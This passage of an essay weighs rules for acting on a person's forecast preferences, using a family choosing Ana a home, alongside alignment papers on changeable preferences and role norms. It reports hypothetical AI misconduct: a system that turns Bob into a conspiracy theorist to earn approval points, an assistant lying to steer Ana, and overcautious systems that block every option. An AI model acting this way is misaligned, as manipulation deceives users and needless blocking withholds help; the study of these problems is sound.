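The calculation relied on equal stakes. Suppose instead that whichever home Ana prefers after the trial, she cares twice as much about getting it as she would after A or C. If p is her chance of preferring the flat, the flat's net advantage is 2p − 1 times the strength of her preference. Under her mother's weights, the totals are:

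- with equal strength: 0.25 × (−0.10) + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.50 × (−0.40) = −0.075, which favours the house
- with double strength after B: 0.25 × (−0.10) + 0.25 × 1.20 + 0.50 × (−0.40) = 0.075, which favours the flat

It is hard to see how anyone could establish that a preference is twice as strong after one procedure as after another. Ana might rate hers at 8 out of 10 after the trial and 4 out of 10 after the discussion, but either procedure could have changed how she uses the scale. Asking how much she would pay doesn't avoid the problem, since a week of talking about her mother's future might change how much she values money.

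MacAskill and colleagues think the right method depends on how much information the theories provide. Some theories only rank the options. Others also measure how much better one option is than another, but perhaps not on a scale they share with rival theories. One method for that case is *variance voting*, which rescales the theories so that each one's values are equally spread out. If every procedure led to a definite preference between just two homes, variance voting would treat the stakes as equal under every procedure, however strongly Ana felt. It treats the procedures fairly but doesn't measure how much she would mind.

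The family could also treat the three possible Anas as three people. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about a group whose members share the same beliefs and each obey the axioms of expected utility. If the group's choices also obey those axioms and respect unanimous preferences, they must maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities. However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the three Anas don't share the same beliefs, because each procedure gives Ana different information. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that any comparison between people needs a further normative justification, and that even one person's preferences may not be clearly comparable across time.

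### Four rules for the family

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a similar problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They imagine an AI system that has full information about the preferences a person could come to have and how its actions would affect which ones the person ends up with. They compare eight possible goals for such a system. Each one either rewards the system for influencing people in undesirable ways or makes it so cautious that it often does nothing. Better predictions would not solve this problem, because the system already has all the information that they could provide.

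Ana's family could consider at least four rules.

*Weighted averaging* uses every forecast and nearly always gives an answer. But somebody has to choose the weights and a common scale for strength of preference, and Ana's case is so close that those choices decide whether the answer is the flat or the house.

*Acting only where all acceptable procedures agree* avoids the need for weights. Ana would probably choose the house after A and C and the flat after B, so the family signs nothing. Carroll and colleagues define a rule of this kind, which they call *unambiguous desirability*. A plan π passes if

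EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

Here θ is a set of preferences that the person could come to have, and EU_θ is the expected value of the plan according to those preferences.

The result depends on what happens if the family does nothing. Suppose Ana would otherwise stay in a damp rented room, and would prefer either home to the room after any of the procedures. Both contracts then pass, and the family still has to choose between them. Now suppose she would prefer the room to the house after the trial, and the room to the flat after the discussion. Both contracts then fail, and she stays in a room that isn't her first choice under any procedure. Blocking every option can do harm here, as it can with the Scientist AI guardrail.

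As with the 20 ways for Ana to reflect, somebody has to judge which procedures belong on the list, and each procedure on the list gets a veto. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who try to correct preferences have to bring in such judgments from outside the theory of preferences. One of its examples is judging what counts as full information.

*Letting present refusal block an action* allows Ana's family to act on a forecast unless Ana, as she is now, objects. If her brother's average favours the flat and Ana refuses it, they can't sign for it. They don't have to sign for the house she wants either, so her present wants have less power than under a rule of always satisfying them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that serves only the wishes its user, Charlie, had at the start. It might go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of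 thought that he would otherwise have come to question. A veto rule would not require the chatbot to encourage them, but Charlie could use his veto to refuse help.

A drawback of this rule is that it protects mistaken refusals. Ana may turn down the flat because she wrongly believes the building has no lift. Her family can tell her about the lift, but if she doesn't believe them, her refusal stands. A person's refusals can also conflict over time. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. Somebody has to decide whether her earlier instruction can override the later one.

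Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a veto for copyright holders, who might object to an AI model that can reproduce their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. They suggest two justifications. Mutual respect may require taking the holders' claims seriously, or everyone might prefer to have such a veto once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. Either could justify Ana's veto, but the second would make it depend on another counterfactual verdict.

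*Postponing irreversible steps until Ana has actually reflected* replaces a forecast with a real verdict. Suppose her family persuades both sellers to wait while she does the trial, and that what she writes on the card tells them nothing new about A or C. The averages for the flat become:

| Ana writes | Her brother's weights | Her mother's weights | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flat" | 0.583 | 0.5125 | Flat |
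| "House" | 0.25 | 0.2625 | House |

Her brother and mother now agree no matter what she writes, although they still disagree about the weights. This won't always happen, but the possibility is a good reason to find out what real reflection would show before arguing about weights.

Waiting has risks too, since the sellers may lose patience and some patients never regain the ability to decide. Ana can start with only one procedure, so her verdict after the trial can't test the forecast of what she would have decided after the discussion alone.

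Delay also gives others time to influence her. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The system loses 100 points the first time because he objects, but seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so it earns 100 points each time after that. Over three or more steps, a system that maximizes the total of his approval at each moment will score higher by influencing him. If Ana's assistant earned points for her approval in this way, her family would have reason to keep it out of the trial. With that precaution, postponement is probably the best of the four rules when waiting does little harm and the contract is hard to undo.

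### Proposals that rely less on extrapolation

Some recent proposals give predicted preferences a smaller role. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, by Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan, proposes minimum standards for all AI systems. Under this proposal, a system should aim at competence, which includes solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not break any of these limits to get a better outcome.

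Suppose Ana's assistant predicts that she would love the flat if she tried it, and would later be grateful for a lie that persuaded her to, such as a claim that the house was already sold. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition might tell the lie if idealized humanity would approve of such deceptions. The floor forbids the lie, whatever Ana or anyone else would want on reflection. Choosing either home would break none of the limits, so the floor allows either.

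Kazeev and Phan defend the floor by arguing that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. This is a good argument for honesty as a general practice, but it doesn't show that an assistant should refuse to tell a lie that would help everyone involved. Refusing to make exceptions is therefore a value judgment. They make another value judgment when they prefer standards that can be checked against something external, such as the facts, to standards based on what people want. They accept that this choice is "tradition-bound".

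Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theories, which identify a good life with happiness, satisfied desires, a list of goods such as friendship and autonomy, or the exercise of virtues. They decline to pick one, and they don't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. An assistant built on their approach wouldn't need to know where Ana's reflection would end. She could choose an assistant that only follows her instructions, or authorize one to remind her of longer-term aims, such as keeping her evenings free.

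The value judgment in Laukkonen and colleagues' proposal is that users and communities should determine what an AI system optimizes for. If Ana wants an assistant that follows instructions and her family wants one that encourages her to spend more time with them, this principle doesn't settle whose choice should prevail.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution, because people's values can also drift, or change when they deliberately adopt a new way of life, without becoming better informed. They therefore propose aligning AI systems with norms for their social roles. A general-purpose assistant should try to be a *good assistant*, which admits that it is unsure what a person wants and doesn't pretend to know which of two hard-to-compare options is better. It would help Ana arrange a trial and understand the costs, and leave the choice to her.

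Anyone using this proposal has to judge what good assistance is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on the norms, so someone also has to decide who the stakeholders are. Kazeev and Phan object that if the negotiators hold values that violate the floor, the process may endorse those values. An agreement may also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which draws on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument, notes that common training methods use a snapshot of people's judgments, which doesn't update automatically as users and the world change.

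Role norms offer less guidance when the person can't choose. If Ana were unconscious and her relatives had to pick a nursing home for her, an assistant could explain the options and correct their mistakes, but the relatives would still have to decide which forecast of her wishes to follow.
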